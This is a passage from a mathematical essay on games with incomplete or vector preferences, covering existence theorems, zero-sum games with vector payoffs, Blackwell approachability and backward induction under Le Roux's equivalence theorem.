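| 2 | 3.2 | 2.76 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.04 | 7.5 | −0.72 |

Each extra unit raises revenue and lowers profit, so all three outputs are maximal and the game has three equilibria. Yet no weighted sum of revenue and profit makes 2 units firm 2's best choice. The firm prefers 1 unit to 2 if its weight on profit is above about 0.22, and 3 units to 2 if that weight is below about 0.60. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions.

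Concavity fails because the price falls sharply when firm 2 adds a second unit but much less when it adds a third. An even chance of producing 1 or 3 units would yield an average profit of 3.11 and average revenue of 6.75, which beats producing 2 units. The function φ still selects 2 units, as the last column shows.

The function can also be interpreted as a rule in which the firm compares its total cost with the cost at the reference point, 3.64 in this example. If its cost is at least that high, the firm looks at profit, and otherwise it looks at revenue. It therefore notices the lost profit if it produces 3 units, which cost 5.46, and the lost revenue if it produces 1 unit, which costs 1.82.

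### Organizations with factions

An organization can have incomplete preferences even if everyone in it has total preferences. Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues motivate their duopoly model with the example of a firm whose owners want profit and whose managers want revenue. If the firm changes its plan only when one side gains and neither loses, vector payoffs describe its preferences.

In equilibrium, then, no organization can agree internally on a different plan, given what the others are doing. This makes the large number of equilibria less puzzling. Two firms with the same factions may behave differently because they started with different plans and neither could agree to change. The current plan is also a natural reference point, since it stays in place until both factions accept an alternative.

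Using a weighted sum requires the stronger assumption that the factions have settled how much revenue a given amount of profit is worth and apply the same rate to every decision. This may fit a firm with a powerful chief executive or a fixed bonus formula, but it fits less well where the factions bargain over each proposal separately.

Factions also change the argument about mixing. Suppose the payoffs (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.9, 0.9) go to the owners and the managers, and each side maximises its own expected payoff. Both sides prefer a coin toss between the first two plans to the compromise, because each expects 1 instead of 0.9. Neither has to compare profit with revenue, so the case for the coin toss is stronger than it is for a single conflicted person. But if the losing side can still veto the result, it will, because otherwise it gets 0 instead of 0.9. The compromise is therefore stable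 unless the factions can commit to the coin toss in advance.

Giving another faction a veto usually cannot remove an equilibrium, because it makes the organization's plans harder to change. The exception is when the existing factions are all indifferent between two plans and the new faction prefers one of them, which gives the organization a strict preference it didn't have before.

An organization that decides by majority vote among three factions, rather than by unanimity, can have preferences that are total but cyclic, as in the earlier example with three criteria. Bade's theorem does not cover such preferences, because no transitive completion can keep every strict preference in a cycle.

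### When does an equilibrium exist?

A finite game with vector payoffs has an equilibrium in mixed strategies even if the players' preferences are not total. We can choose any positive weights for the components of each player's payoff and apply Nash's theorem to the game in which payoffs are the weighted sums. The resulting equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the original game, because a deviation that a player strictly preferred would raise that player's weighted sum. For players with other preferences over lotteries, a one-way utility of Aumann's kind can replace the weighted sum.

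Scalarization works only if the preferences have a completion that numbers can represent. Economists wanted existence theorems that did not depend on this, and HET Website's *Incomplete and Intransitive Preferences* credits Andreu Mas-Colell with the breakthrough in 1974. Earlier work had often avoided totality by assuming infinitely many agents. Mas-Colell proved that a market with finitely many traders has an equilibrium even if their preferences are neither total nor transitive. The theorem still requires preferences to be continuous, so that small changes in the bundles do not undo a strict preference, and convex, so that the bundles a trader prefers to any given one form a convex set. It also requires that no bundle is preferred to itself and that for every bundle there is a better one.

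Shafer and Sonnenschein (1975), in *Equilibrium in abstract economies without ordered preferences*, proved a corresponding result for abstract economies, which are games where a player's available strategies may depend on what the others do, as a shopper's budget depends on prices. Gérard Debreu had introduced abstract economies for players with utility functions (Martins-da-Rocha and Topuzu, 2008).

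For an ordinary game with finitely many players, the theorem requires three conditions. Let Pᵢ(s) be the set of strategies that player i would strictly prefer to switch to from the profile s.

- **Strategies:** each player's strategy set is a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex subset of a finite-dimensional space.
- **Continuity:** if player i prefers to switch to t at the profile s, the same is true for all strategies close enough to t and all profiles close enough to s.
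- **Convexity:** a player's current strategy sᵢ is never a weighted average of strategies in Pᵢ(s).

In an abstract economy, the set of available strategies must also be non-empty, closed and convex, and vary continuously with the others' choices.

The proof replaces utility with a distance. For each profile s and possible switch t, let dᵢ(s, t) be the distance from the pair (s, t) to the nearest pair at which player i does not prefer to switch. By continuity, this distance is positive exactly when the player prefers to switch.

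1. For each profile s, find the strategies t that maximise dᵢ(s, t), and add all their weighted averages.
2. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, there is a profile s* in which every player's strategy is in the set that step 1 produces for s*.
3. Suppose that player i prefers some switch at s*. Then the maximum distance is positive, so the player prefers to switch to every strategy that maximises it.
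4. The player's current strategy is a weighted average of those strategies, which contradicts convexity. No player therefore prefers to switch, and s* is an equilibrium.

The proof depends only on whether a player prefers a switch to staying put. The player doesn't have to rank two possible switches or combine two comparisons into a third, so the proof needs neither totality nor transitivity.

Without convexity, an equilibrium may not exist even when preferences are total. Suppose two players each choose a number from 0 to 1. The first wants to match the second, and the second wants to be as far from the first as possible. In an equilibrium the numbers would have to be equal, but the second player would then rather move to one of the ends, so there is no equilibrium. The second player's preferences aren't convex, because when both players choose 1/2, the second prefers 0 and 1 to 1/2, even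 though 1/2 is their average.

Vector payoffs can violate the continuity condition. A payoff of (1, 1) is strictly better than (1, 0), but (x, 1) is not if x is even slightly below 1. The theorem does apply if the components are continuous and concave and we count only deviations that improve every component. It then guarantees what Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues call a weak equilibrium, from which no player can improve every component. In the game with T and B, Row playing T with probability 1/2 and Column playing L with probability exactly 1/4 is a weak equilibrium but not an equilibrium. Positive weights therefore give a stronger result where they can be used.

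The method can also fail when strategies have infinitely many dimensions, because adding weighted averages, as in step 1, can destroy the continuity that the fixed-point theorem needs. *Existence of Maximal Elements and Equilibria in Linear Topological Spaces* points out this problem and uses a different proof to allow for infinitely many goods and a countable infinity of agents.

Other theorems replace convexity with strategic complementarity, which roughly means that each player wants to do more when the others do more. Standard conditions of this kind guarantee a pure equilibrium when preferences are total. *Complementarity with incomplete preferences* shows that they are not enough when preferences are incomplete, even if there are no cycles of strict preference, and adds a condition called monotone closure. Kukushkin (2010), in *Strategic complementarity and substitutability without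 transitive indifference*, proves that an equilibrium exists in some games where each player's strategies lie on a single scale.

Without continuity, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose the applicant can demand any salary up to $100,000, and the law firm accepts any demand below $100,000 but rejects $100,000 itself. A rejected applicant is unemployed, and the applicant prefers working at the firm for any salary to being unemployed. For any demand the firm would accept, it would also accept a slightly higher one, so the applicant has no maximal demand.

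Shafer and Sonnenschein's proof fails in this example because the distance is zero even for some switches the applicant prefers. At $100,000, the applicant would rather demand $99,000. But at $99,999 the applicant has a job and would not rather demand $99,000, and the same is true at demands as close to $100,000 as we like. The distance is therefore zero for every switch from $100,000, and the fixed point in step 2 is a demand that the applicant wants to abandon.

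*Nash equilibrium in discontinuous games* gives weaker conditions under which a pure equilibrium still exists. It states them in terms of preferences over strategy profiles instead of numerical payoffs, and includes an example where a natural further generalization fails.

A gap in preferences can also restore an equilibrium that a discontinuity has destroyed. Suppose a rejected applicant joins the orchestra instead of becoming unemployed. If the applicant prefers the law firm to the orchestra at salaries near $100,000, there is still no maximal demand. But if the applicant cannot compare the orchestra with the law firm at any salary, then demanding $100,000, which leads to the orchestra, is maximal.

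## What happens to zero-sum games and the minimax theorem?

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Each cell of the payoff matrix therefore needs only one number. The row player (Row) wants it to be high, and the column player (Column) wants it to be low. Much of the theory of these games depends on totality. If the players cannot compare some outcomes, equilibria still exist, but they may have different payoffs, and a strategy from one equilibrium may be a bad reply to a strategy from another.

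### The value of an ordinary game

John von Neumann's minimax theorem gives every finite zero-sum game a value v. Row has a mixed strategy whose expected payoff is at least v whatever Column does, and Column has one that keeps Row's expected payoff at or below v. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) restates the theorem: if Row can get an expected payoff of at least c whatever mixed strategy Column announces in advance, Row can also do so without the announcement.

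For example, suppose that Row gets 1 if both players choose the same side of a coin and 0 otherwise. If Column announces that it will choose heads with probability q, Row's expected payoff is q from choosing heads and 1 − q from choosing tails. The larger of these is always at least 1/2. Without the announcement, Row can still get an expected payoff of 1/2 by choosing each side with equal probability.

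Equilibrium strategies are also exchangeable. Let u be Row's expected payoff, and suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Then

u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y).

The first and third inequalities hold because Row cannot gain by deviating from an equilibrium, and the second and fourth because Column cannot. The chain begins and ends with the same payoff, so all four payoffs are equal, and (x, y′) and (x′, y) are equilibria too. Each player can therefore work out a good strategy without knowing which equilibrium the other has in mind.

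Every step of the chain needs totality. Without it, an equilibrium strategy may be incomparable to a deviation rather than at least as good as it, and four incomparable pairs in a row imply nothing.

### Shapley's weights

Zero-sum games with vector payoffs came out of military planning. Fred Rigby recalls a study of one force trying to move while another tried to stop it, in a historical note to Shapley and Rigby (1959), *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs*, the published version of Lloyd Shapley's paper. Each pair of plans led to a delay and to losses for the moving force. Some exchange rate between delay and losses had to exist, since both would matter in the next battle, but attempts to estimate it "failed completely". Rigby's group solved the game under several arbitrary rates and passed the general problem to Shapley.

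Shapley (1956), in *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs*, assumes that Row wants every component high, Column wants every component low, and neither has a view about which components matter more. He defines two kinds of equilibrium:

- In a strong equilibrium, neither player can improve one component without making another worse. This is what we have been calling an equilibrium. (It has nothing to do with Aumann's strong Nash equilibrium, which concerns groups.)
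- In a weak equilibrium, neither player can improve every component at once.

Let A be the matrix of vectors. Suppose Row has a list of weights a and Column has a list b, with one weight per component. These weights define an ordinary game in which Row's payoff is the weighted sum a·A and Column's is −b·A. Shapley proved that a pair of strategies is a strong equilibrium of A exactly when it is an equilibrium of some such game with all weights positive. It is a weak equilibrium exactly when it is an equilibrium of some such game in which the weights are non-negative and each player has at least one positive weight.

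One direction is familiar from the last section: a deviation that a player strictly preferred would raise that player's weighted sum.

For the other direction, Shapley finds the weights as described earlier for Bade's extension of the theorem. He takes the set of reachable payoffs and all payoffs below them, and gets Row's weights from a flat surface that touches this set at the equilibrium payoff. Row's weights cannot be negative, because the set contains everything below that payoff. Column's weights come from the same construction with the signs reversed.

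A strong equilibrium requires a surface whose weights are all positive. Such a surface always exists in a finite game because the set of payoffs a player can reach has flat faces. If that set were a disc, its highest point would be maximal, but the only line touching the disc there is horizontal and gives the first component no weight. The result for strong equilibria is therefore more complicated when there are infinitely many strategies.

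If both players have the same positive weights, the weighted game is an ordinary zero-sum game, so the minimax theorem is enough to show that it has an equilibrium. But using the same weights for both players does not find every equilibrium, as Corley shows in *Games with Vector Payoffs*. In one of his examples, Row can move from (0, 0) to (2, −1), and Column can move from (0, 0) to (1, −2). Neither move is an improvement for the player who can make it, so (0, 0) is an equilibrium. But it is an equilibrium of the weighted game only if Row weights the second component at least twice as much as the first and Column weights the first at least twice as much as the second, so their weights must differ.

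When the weights differ, the weighted game is no longer zero-sum, and both players may gain from the same change. If the blocking force cares mostly about sinking ships and the convoy mostly about arriving on time, both prefer two ships sunk and no delay to no ships sunk and a day's delay.

### Two games without a value

Suppose Row is trying to stop a convoy, and each payoff gives the convoy's delay in days and the number of ships it loses. Column, who commands the convoy, chooses between two routes.

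| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| B | (0.5, 0) | (0, 2) |

Route L means delay and route R means lost ships, so Column never strictly prefers one to the other. Row prefers T against L and B against R. The pure equilibria are therefore TL, with a day's delay, and BR, with two ships lost. Neither payoff is better for either player, so the game has no single value.

The strategies are not exchangeable either. If Row plays T from the first equilibrium and Column plays R from the second, Row gets (0, 1) and would rather have played B. If Row plays B and Column plays L, Row would rather have played T. So Row has to guess which equilibrium Column has in mind, even though the players' interests are opposed.

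Let c be the weight that Column puts on delay, and 1 − c the weight on ships. Against T, Column chooses L if c is 1/2 or less. Against B, Column chooses R if c is 0.8 or more. A convoy commander with a fixed exchange rate between delay and ships has a single value of c, and so would accept at most one of TL and BR as an equilibrium.

All four cells are weak equilibria. At BL, for instance, Row can increase the delay but not the losses, so Row would have no reason to switch if it gave delay no weight.

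Mixed strategies add many more strong equilibria. If Column randomises between the routes, Row can play T more often only by increasing the expected delay and reducing the expected losses, so Row has no better reply than the current one. Column can never improve both components. Every profile in which Column gives both routes a positive probability is therefore an equilibrium. Rigby notes that payoffs with K + 1 components typically produce a family of equilibria with 2K free parameters, because each player has K exchange rates to settle. Here K is 1, and the two parameters are the probabilities of T and L.

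Rigby thought that even a large set of equilibria could be useful, because an analyst might use it to see which exchange rates were worth investigating. In the convoy game, it would help to know whether Column's c is nearer 0.5 or 0.8. In the following game, the set of equilibria does not have even this use.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The two components always add up to 1, so any two different payoffs are incomparable, and every profile, pure or mixed, is an equilibrium. The equilibrium strategies are interchangeable only because no profile is ruled out. We call this the matching game.

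Aumann believed that exchangeability survived in zero-sum games with vector payoffs. Corley gives a counterexample with the payoffs (0, 1) and (1, 1) in the top row and (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the bottom row. Top-left is an equilibrium. So is the profile in which Row plays the top row with probability 1/4 and Column plays the left column with probability 3/4. But if Row takes the top row from the first and Column takes the mixture from the second, Column would do better to play left for certain.

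Corley also uses this game to show that the minimax theorem does not carry over in the obvious way. For each of Column's strategies, he finds the payoffs that are maximal for Row, then takes the minimal payoffs among these. These minimal payoffs form the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Reversing the order of the two steps gives a curve that meets the line at (1, 0) and otherwise lies above it. For example, the point (0.52, 0.64) on the curve is better for Row in both components than (0.5, 0.5) on the line.

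In an ordinary game, the payoff Row can guarantee is never higher than the payoff Column can hold Row to. The points on the curve are not payoffs Row can guarantee. When Row uses the strategy associated with (0.52, 0.64), Column can produce (0.6, 0.4) instead, and that choice is equally permissible.

### Securing an average in repeated play

A player with vector payoffs can still seek a guarantee, but it must be that the payoff falls in a set S of acceptable payoffs, rather than that it is at least some number c. Abernethy and colleagues show with a simple game that the minimax theorem can fail for guarantees of this kind. Row picks x and Column picks y, both between 0 and 1. The payoff is the pair (x, y), and S contains the pairs with x = y. Row can match y if Column announces it first, but no single choice of x works against every y.

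Row can do better if the game is repeated. By copying Column's previous number each round, Row ensures that their totals never differ by more than 1, so the difference between their averages approaches zero.

Blackwell turned this idea into a general theorem in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956). Row's strategy for the repeated game may depend on all earlier play. A set S is approachable if Row has a strategy that brings the average payoff as close to S as we like and keeps it there, with probability as near to 1 as we like. The number of rounds this takes must not depend on what Column does.

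A closed, convex set S is approachable exactly when, for every mixed strategy of Column's, Row has a reply whose expected payoff lies in S. This is the version of the minimax theorem in which Column announces a mixed strategy first, except that Row is now guaranteed only that the average payoff approaches S in the long run.

In the matching game, let S contain only the point (0.5, 0.5). If Row plays T and B with equal probability, the expected payoff is (0.5, 0.5) whatever Column does. The condition therefore holds, and Row can secure this average without looking at past rounds. Row cannot secure any other single payoff, because Column can force the same average by randomising equally between L and R.

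Some goals in the convoy game require Row to adapt to earlier play. Suppose Row wants the average payoff to meet two goals: days plus ships should be at least 1, and ships plus twice the days should be at least 1.5. If Column announces the probability q of taking route L, Row can meet both goals by playing T when q is at least 1/2 and B otherwise. Without the announcement, only T is sure to meet the first goal in a single round, and T misses the second if Column takes route R, so no single-round strategy guarantees both. But Blackwell's theorem implies that Row can approach both goals in repeated play.

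Row does this by correcting the current shortfall. If the average so far is (0.2, 0.9), it meets the first goal but scores only 1.3 on the second. The nearest acceptable payoff is (0.28, 0.94). Reaching it takes twice as much extra delay as extra losses, so Row plays the next round as an ordinary zero-sum game with a weight of 2 on delay and 1 on losses. An even mixture of T and B has a weighted payoff of 1.5 against either route, which moves the average towards the target.

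*A survey of solution concepts in multicriteria games* (Anand, Shashishekhar and colleagues, 1995) gives the calculation behind the proof. In round n, the expected squared distance from the target falls by a fraction 2/n, apart from an error of order 1/n², so it shrinks to zero roughly in proportion to 1/n.

If Column has a mixed strategy against which no reply by Row gives an expected payoff in S, Column can play it in every round and keep the average payoff at least a fixed distance from S. Every closed convex set is therefore either approachable by Row or excludable by Column. A nonconvex set can be neither. In Blackwell's example, the set consists of two separate line segments, and Row can repeatedly bring the average back to it but cannot keep it there.

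Players can use the theorem to work out what they can secure, but may be unable to choose what to aim for from their preferences alone. In the matching game, Row can secure (0.5, 0.5) but does not prefer it to (1, 0) or (0, 1). The theorem is most useful to someone who already has a target for each component, such as a firm that has set minimum levels of profit and sales.

### Comparing sets of possible payoffs

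A player who meets the opponent only once needs to be cautious in a different way. *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs* (Hamel and Löhne, 2017) compares strategies by the whole set of expected payoffs the opponent could bring about against each one.

For each of Row's strategies p, let V(p) be the set of payoffs that are at least as good for Row as some payoff possible under p. If V(p′) is strictly contained in V(p), then p′ protects Row better, because every payoff possible under p′ is at least as good as some payoff possible under p. A strategy p is optimal in this sense if no other strategy's set is strictly contained in V(p). When payoffs have a single component, this is von Neumann's maximin rule.

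In the matching game, Row's only optimal strategy is the even mixture, which gives (0.5, 0.5) whatever Column does. Any other mixture also allows payoffs with one component below 0.5. Column's only optimal strategy is an even mixture for the same reason. The rule therefore selects a single profile, whereas Shapley's theorem allowed every profile.

The value of this protection depends on whether the player cares about averages. In a single play, the even mixture ends in (1, 0) or (0, 1), like any other strategy. Someone who shares Lederman's doubts about averages has no reason to prefer the even mixture.

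In the convoy game, the rule excludes nothing, because playing T more often increases the delay on route L but reduces the losses on route R. Hamel and Löhne's own example falls between these extremes. Its numbers are Row's losses, so Row wants them low.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| B | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |

No strategy of Row's is at least as good as another against both columns. But reducing the probability of T from 2/3 to 1/3 lowers Row's worst expected loss from (3, 11/3) to (2, 10/3). The optimal strategies are those that play T with probability 1/3 or less.

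Each player can find an optimal strategy without considering which one the other will use, so these strategies are exchangeable by definition. But the resulting profile may not be an equilibrium in Shapley's sense. Row's and Column's problems also lack the common value they have in an ordinary game.

The rule can also recommend a strategy that every set of positive weights rejects. In another of Hamel and Löhne's examples, Row's losses are:

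| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | (0, 0) | (3, −3) |
| Row 2 | (−3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Row 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Row 3 is optimal because any other strategy risks a loss above 1 in some component. But if the first component has at least as much weight as the second, row 2 never has a positive weighted loss, and if the first has less weight, row 1 never does. A player with any exchange rate would therefore avoid the certain loss of (1, 1). I think this is a serious objection if the player has an exchange rate but doesn't know it. It is weaker if no such rate exists, because a gain in one component, however large, may then not make up for a loss of 3 in the other.

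Hamel and Löhne prove that every finite zero-sum game with vector payoffs has a profile that is a strong equilibrium and in which both strategies are optimal under their rule. To find one, they add up the components of each payoff, solve the resulting ordinary game, and replace each player's strategy with an optimal one that protects at least as well. But a game may have several such profiles, and exchanging strategies between them can destroy the equilibrium. *Two-stage decision making with set relations* (2026) notes that a worst-case profile can have a payoff no worse than an equilibrium's, and concludes that it is unclear what to recommend to the players.

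### Total preferences without continuity

Totality does not guarantee an equilibrium either, because the minimax theorem also depends on the Archimedean axiom, the continuity condition among von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Fishburn's *On the Foundations of Game Theory* disproved R. M. Thrall's claim, which Aumann and others had repeated, that utilities without this property were "perfectly satisfactory for game theory".

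His players have total preferences but rank vectors lexicographically, comparing the second components only when the first are equal. Row prefers vectors that rank higher, and Column prefers vectors that rank lower.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

The game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. If Column plays L with any positive probability, Row's best reply is to play T for certain, because T maximises the first component. Column's best reply to T is to play R for certain. But then the first component is 0 whatever Row does, so Row switches to B, which gives a higher second component. Column's best reply to B is L, and Row's best reply to L is T again.

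Row does not even have a maximin strategy. If Row plays T with a small positive probability a, Column plays R and the payoff is (0, 1 − a). Row would like a to be as small as possible, but if a is 0, Column can safely switch to L and the payoff drops to (0, 0). In another of Fishburn's games, each player has a strategy that is best in the worst case, but there is still no equilibrium.

When a lexicographic game does have equilibria, they are all equally good and their strategies are exchangeable. This follows from the chain of inequalities at the start of this section, which requires only that comparisons be total and transitive, as lexicographic comparisons are.

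Fishburn's first game has equilibria if neither player ranks the two components. Every profile in which both players give each of their strategies a positive probability is then an equilibrium, because any change that raises one component lowers the other. The lexicographic ranking is one completion of these preferences, and under it the game has no equilibrium.

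## Does backward induction still work?

In a sequential game, players move one after another and see all earlier moves. The game can be drawn as a tree in which one player chooses a branch at each decision point and every complete path leads to an outcome. A strategy specifies a choice at each of a player's decision points, including those that play never reaches. Backward induction solves a finite sequential game by starting with the last decisions, replacing each with the outcome of the branch that player would choose, and working back to the start. In 1953, Harold Kuhn used this method to prove that every finite sequential game with numerical payoffs has a Nash equilibrium.

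The part of a game that follows a decision point is a subgame. A strategy profile is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. Reinhard Selten introduced this condition in 1965, and it rules out empty threats. Suppose an applicant would rather join a law firm than an orchestra, even without a bonus, but threatens to join the orchestra unless the firm offers a bonus. Offering the bonus can be part of a Nash equilibrium, but not of a subgame perfect one, because the applicant would join the firm without it.

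Backward induction yields exactly the subgame perfect equilibria when preferences are total, but it can fail when some outcomes are incomparable, even in a game with one player and two decisions.

### Ending up with A when A+ was available

The example comes from Le Roux. The player first decides whether to take A or move on to a choice between B and A+. As before, the player prefers A+ to A and cannot compare either with B.

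1. At the later decision, B is maximal, because the player does not prefer A+ to B. Suppose we select B.
2. The first decision is now between A and B. A is maximal, because the player does not prefer B to A. Suppose we select A.
3. The player ends up with A, but could have moved on and taken A+.

The player has four possible strategies, and only two of them are equilibria.

| First decision | Later decision | Outcome | Equilibrium? |
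|---|---|---|---|
| take A | B | A | no |
| take A | A+ | A | no |
| move on | B | B | yes |
| move on | A+ | A+ | yes |

Backward induction can produce any of these strategies except the second. It can produce the first, which gives the player A when A+ is available, because it checks one decision at a time, looking only at what follows from that decision. At the later decision, switching from B to A+ is no improvement. At the first decision, moving on would give the player B instead of A, which is no improvement either. To get A+, the player has to change both decisions. This cannot happen in a finite game with total preferences, because if no single change improves the outcome that follows from the changed decision, no combination of changes helps the player either.

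The property that fails is negative transitivity, which requires that a player who does not prefer x to y, or y to z, also does not prefer x to z. Here the player does not prefer A+ to B, or B to A, but does prefer A+ to A. Money pumps rely on the same pattern.

Some preferences with gaps still satisfy negative transitivity. For example, a player who could not compare any of the three jobs could choose any of them without regret. Bruyère and Raskin (2025) note in *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations* that under this condition we can count x as at least as good as y whenever the player does not prefer y to x. The result is a total preorder with the same strict preferences, so backward induction works as usual. If negative transitivity fails for some x, y and z, we can substitute them for A+, B and A in the tree and get the same bad result. Backward induction is therefore reliable in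 all finite games exactly when every player's strict preferences are negatively transitive.

The problem can also arise when payoffs are ordinary numbers. Le Roux describes players who care first about their own payoff. If two outcomes pay them the same, they prefer one only if it is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody. Suppose such a player and two others receive (1, 3, 0), (1, 2, 0) or (1, 0, 5), with the player's own payoff listed first. The player prefers the first outcome to the second but can't compare either with the third, just as with A+, A and B.

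According to Le Roux, Thomas Krieger noticed in 2003 that backward induction may not yield a Nash equilibrium in sequential games with several criteria. The three jobs illustrate this if their payoffs are (3, 1) for A+, (2, 0) for A and (0, 2) for B. Krieger still proved that such games have Nash equilibria, apparently by using probabilities and Nash's theorem, neither of which Le Roux's proof needs.

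### Le Roux's equivalence theorem

Preferences are acyclic if no chain of strict preferences leads from an outcome back to itself. They need not be total, or even transitive: someone may prefer x to y and y to z without having a view about x and z. Le Roux proves that, for any given outcomes and preferences, the following statements are equivalent:

- Every player's preferences are acyclic.
- Every finite sequential game with these outcomes has a Nash equilibrium.
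- Every finite sequential game with these outcomes has a subgame perfect equilibrium.

To find a subgame perfect equilibrium when preferences are acyclic, we first turn each player's preferences into a full ranking of the game's outcomes.

1. Find an outcome to which the player prefers no other, and put it at the top. There must be one, because the game has finitely many outcomes and the preferences contain no cycle.
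2. Remove that outcome and repeat the step with those that remain, until the list is complete. If the player prefers x to y, then x comes off first, so the list keeps every strict preference.
3. Do the same for every player and solve the game by backward induction. Kuhn's result guarantees that this gives a subgame perfect equilibrium for the full rankings.
4. Return to the original preferences. The profile is still a subgame perfect equilibrium, because removing strict preferences cannot give anyone a new reason to deviate.

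Every subgame perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so the third statement implies the second.

Conversely, if every game has a Nash equilibrium, preferences are acyclic. Suppose a player's preferences contain a cycle, and the player faces a single decision among the outcomes in that cycle. Whatever the player chooses, they prefer another available outcome, so the game has no equilibrium. This would happen to the person in the first section whose majority vote among three criteria produced a cycle.

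Le Roux checked the whole proof in Coq, a program that verifies each step of a formal argument. In 2006, René Vestergaard had formalised Kuhn's result in Coq, but only for games with two options at every decision and whole-number payoffs. Le Roux's proof is also constructive, so it gives a method for computing an equilibrium, as long as we can determine for any two outcomes whether a player prefers one to the other.

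### Filling the gaps first

The theorem also shows how to repair backward induction, which is to complete each player's preferences before solving the game and use the same completion at every decision. In the example, choosing B over A+ and then A over B fills one gap with B ≽ A+ and the other with A ≽ B. Together these imply A ≽ A+, which contradicts the player's preference for A+ over A, so no completion allows both choices.

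If we leave out ties, the player's preferences have three completions.

| Completed ranking | Later decision | First decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| B ≻ A+ ≻ A | B | move on | B |
| A+ ≻ B ≻ A | A+ | move on | A+ |
| A+ ≻ A ≻ B | A+ | move on | A+ |

The completion we choose determines whether the player ends up in the orchestra or the law firm, but the player never takes A. The resulting strategy is also an equilibrium under the original preferences, so the player does not have to adopt the completed ranking. In a game with several criteria, putting a positive weight on each criterion gives a suitable completion.

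Completing preferences finds at least one subgame perfect equilibrium in every finite game, but may miss others. Suppose the firm first decides whether to offer the bonus, and the applicant then chooses between the firm and the orchestra. The firm most prefers to hire without the bonus, then to hire with it, and least prefers to lose the applicant. Since the applicant cannot compare B with A+ or A, any combination of replies is permissible.

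| Reply to a bonus | Reply to no bonus | Firm's best offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| law firm | law firm | no bonus | A |
| law firm | orchestra | bonus | A+ |
| orchestra | law firm | no bonus | A |
| orchestra | orchestra | either | B |

Each row describes one subgame perfect equilibrium, except the last, which describes two, one for each offer. In the second row, the applicant gets the bonus by threatening to join the orchestra if the firm doesn't offer it. The threat is credible because the applicant does not prefer A to B. Hiring with a bonus was not an equilibrium when the firm and the applicant moved simultaneously.

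The equilibrium in the third row is not subgame perfect under any completion, because that would again require both B ≽ A+ and A ≽ B. Bade's theorem, that the equilibria of a game with gaps are exactly those of its completions, therefore does not extend to subgame perfect equilibrium. One completion can support the third row as a Nash equilibrium because Nash equilibrium puts a condition only on the applicant's reply to the offer the firm actually makes, while subgame perfection puts a condition on both replies. Analysing the game through its completions therefore misses this subgame perfect equilibrium, which may be an advantage, since it is strange to accept a job only if the employer withholds the bonus.

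Another approach is to keep all the permissible choices at each decision instead of selecting one. Le Roux used it in 2006 to find equilibria of sequential games with partially ordered payoffs. In *Discrete Non Determinism and Nash Equilibria for Strategy-Based Games* (2007), Le Roux considers that result superseded by the equivalence theorem, but applies the idea to games with simultaneous moves.

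Such games may have no pure equilibrium, however we complete the preferences. In one of Le Roux's examples, each of two players has two strategies, and at every outcome one player would rather switch strategies. Now suppose the players may randomise. If we extend their preferences to lotteries only where the extension seems natural, every profile in which both players use both strategies is an equilibrium. The exact probabilities do not matter, so Le Roux replaces them with the set of strategies each player might use.

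### Partly ranked goals on a graph

*Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2024) studies two players who take turns moving through a graph. Each has a partial ranking of goals, such as delivering a package or visiting one place before another. A single route may achieve several goals, and which ones it achieves can depend on the whole route, not just where it ends. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore combine each position with a record of progress towards the goals, so the same square on a map counts as two different states depending on whether a package has been delivered. This turns preferences over routes into preferences over final states.

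If both players have the same preferences, any strategies that lead to a maximal state among those they can reach together form an equilibrium. In one example, two drones on a five-by-five grid have ten time steps to deliver three packages. Both rank delivering package 1 and at least one other package above delivering only one package. The first drone starts in a corner, and the second has four starting squares from which they can achieve their best result. From one of these squares, they can do it in nine steps by swapping packages on the way.

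When the players' preferences conflict, Kulkarni and colleagues sort the states into ranks by a player's preferences. A state has rank 0 if the player prefers no other state to it. A state has rank 1 if the player prefers only rank 0 states to it, and so on. The algorithm then checks whether the player can force a state of rank 0 whatever the opponent does, then a state of rank 0 or 1, and so on, until it finds the lowest rank the player can guarantee.

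In another drone example, the first drone ranks delivering package 1 above delivering only package 2 or only package 3. It also ranks delivering both 2 and 3 above delivering only one of them, but does not compare delivering both with delivering package 1. The second drone has the opposite preferences. There are three starting squares from which the second drone can prevent every delivery.

These ranks give a completion, since they preserve every strict preference and treat states in the same layer as equally good. For the three jobs, A+ and B have rank 0 and A has rank 1, so the completed ranking is A+ ∼ B ≻ A. In a finite game, we could therefore use the ranks for backward induction. But the ranks depend on which outcomes the game includes. If we add A++, the law job with an even larger bonus, A+ falls to rank 1, below B, although the player still cannot compare A+ and B.

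Kulkarni and colleagues claim that when two players have opposite preferences, their ranks for a state always add up to the same number. They use this to argue that two strategies form an equilibrium if each gives its player the best possible guarantee. Both claims can fail when preferences have gaps. Let B+ be the orchestra job with a bonus, and suppose one player ranks the jobs within each career by pay but cannot compare jobs in different careers. The other player has the opposite preferences.

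| | A++ | A+ | A | B+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's rank | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Opponent's rank | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

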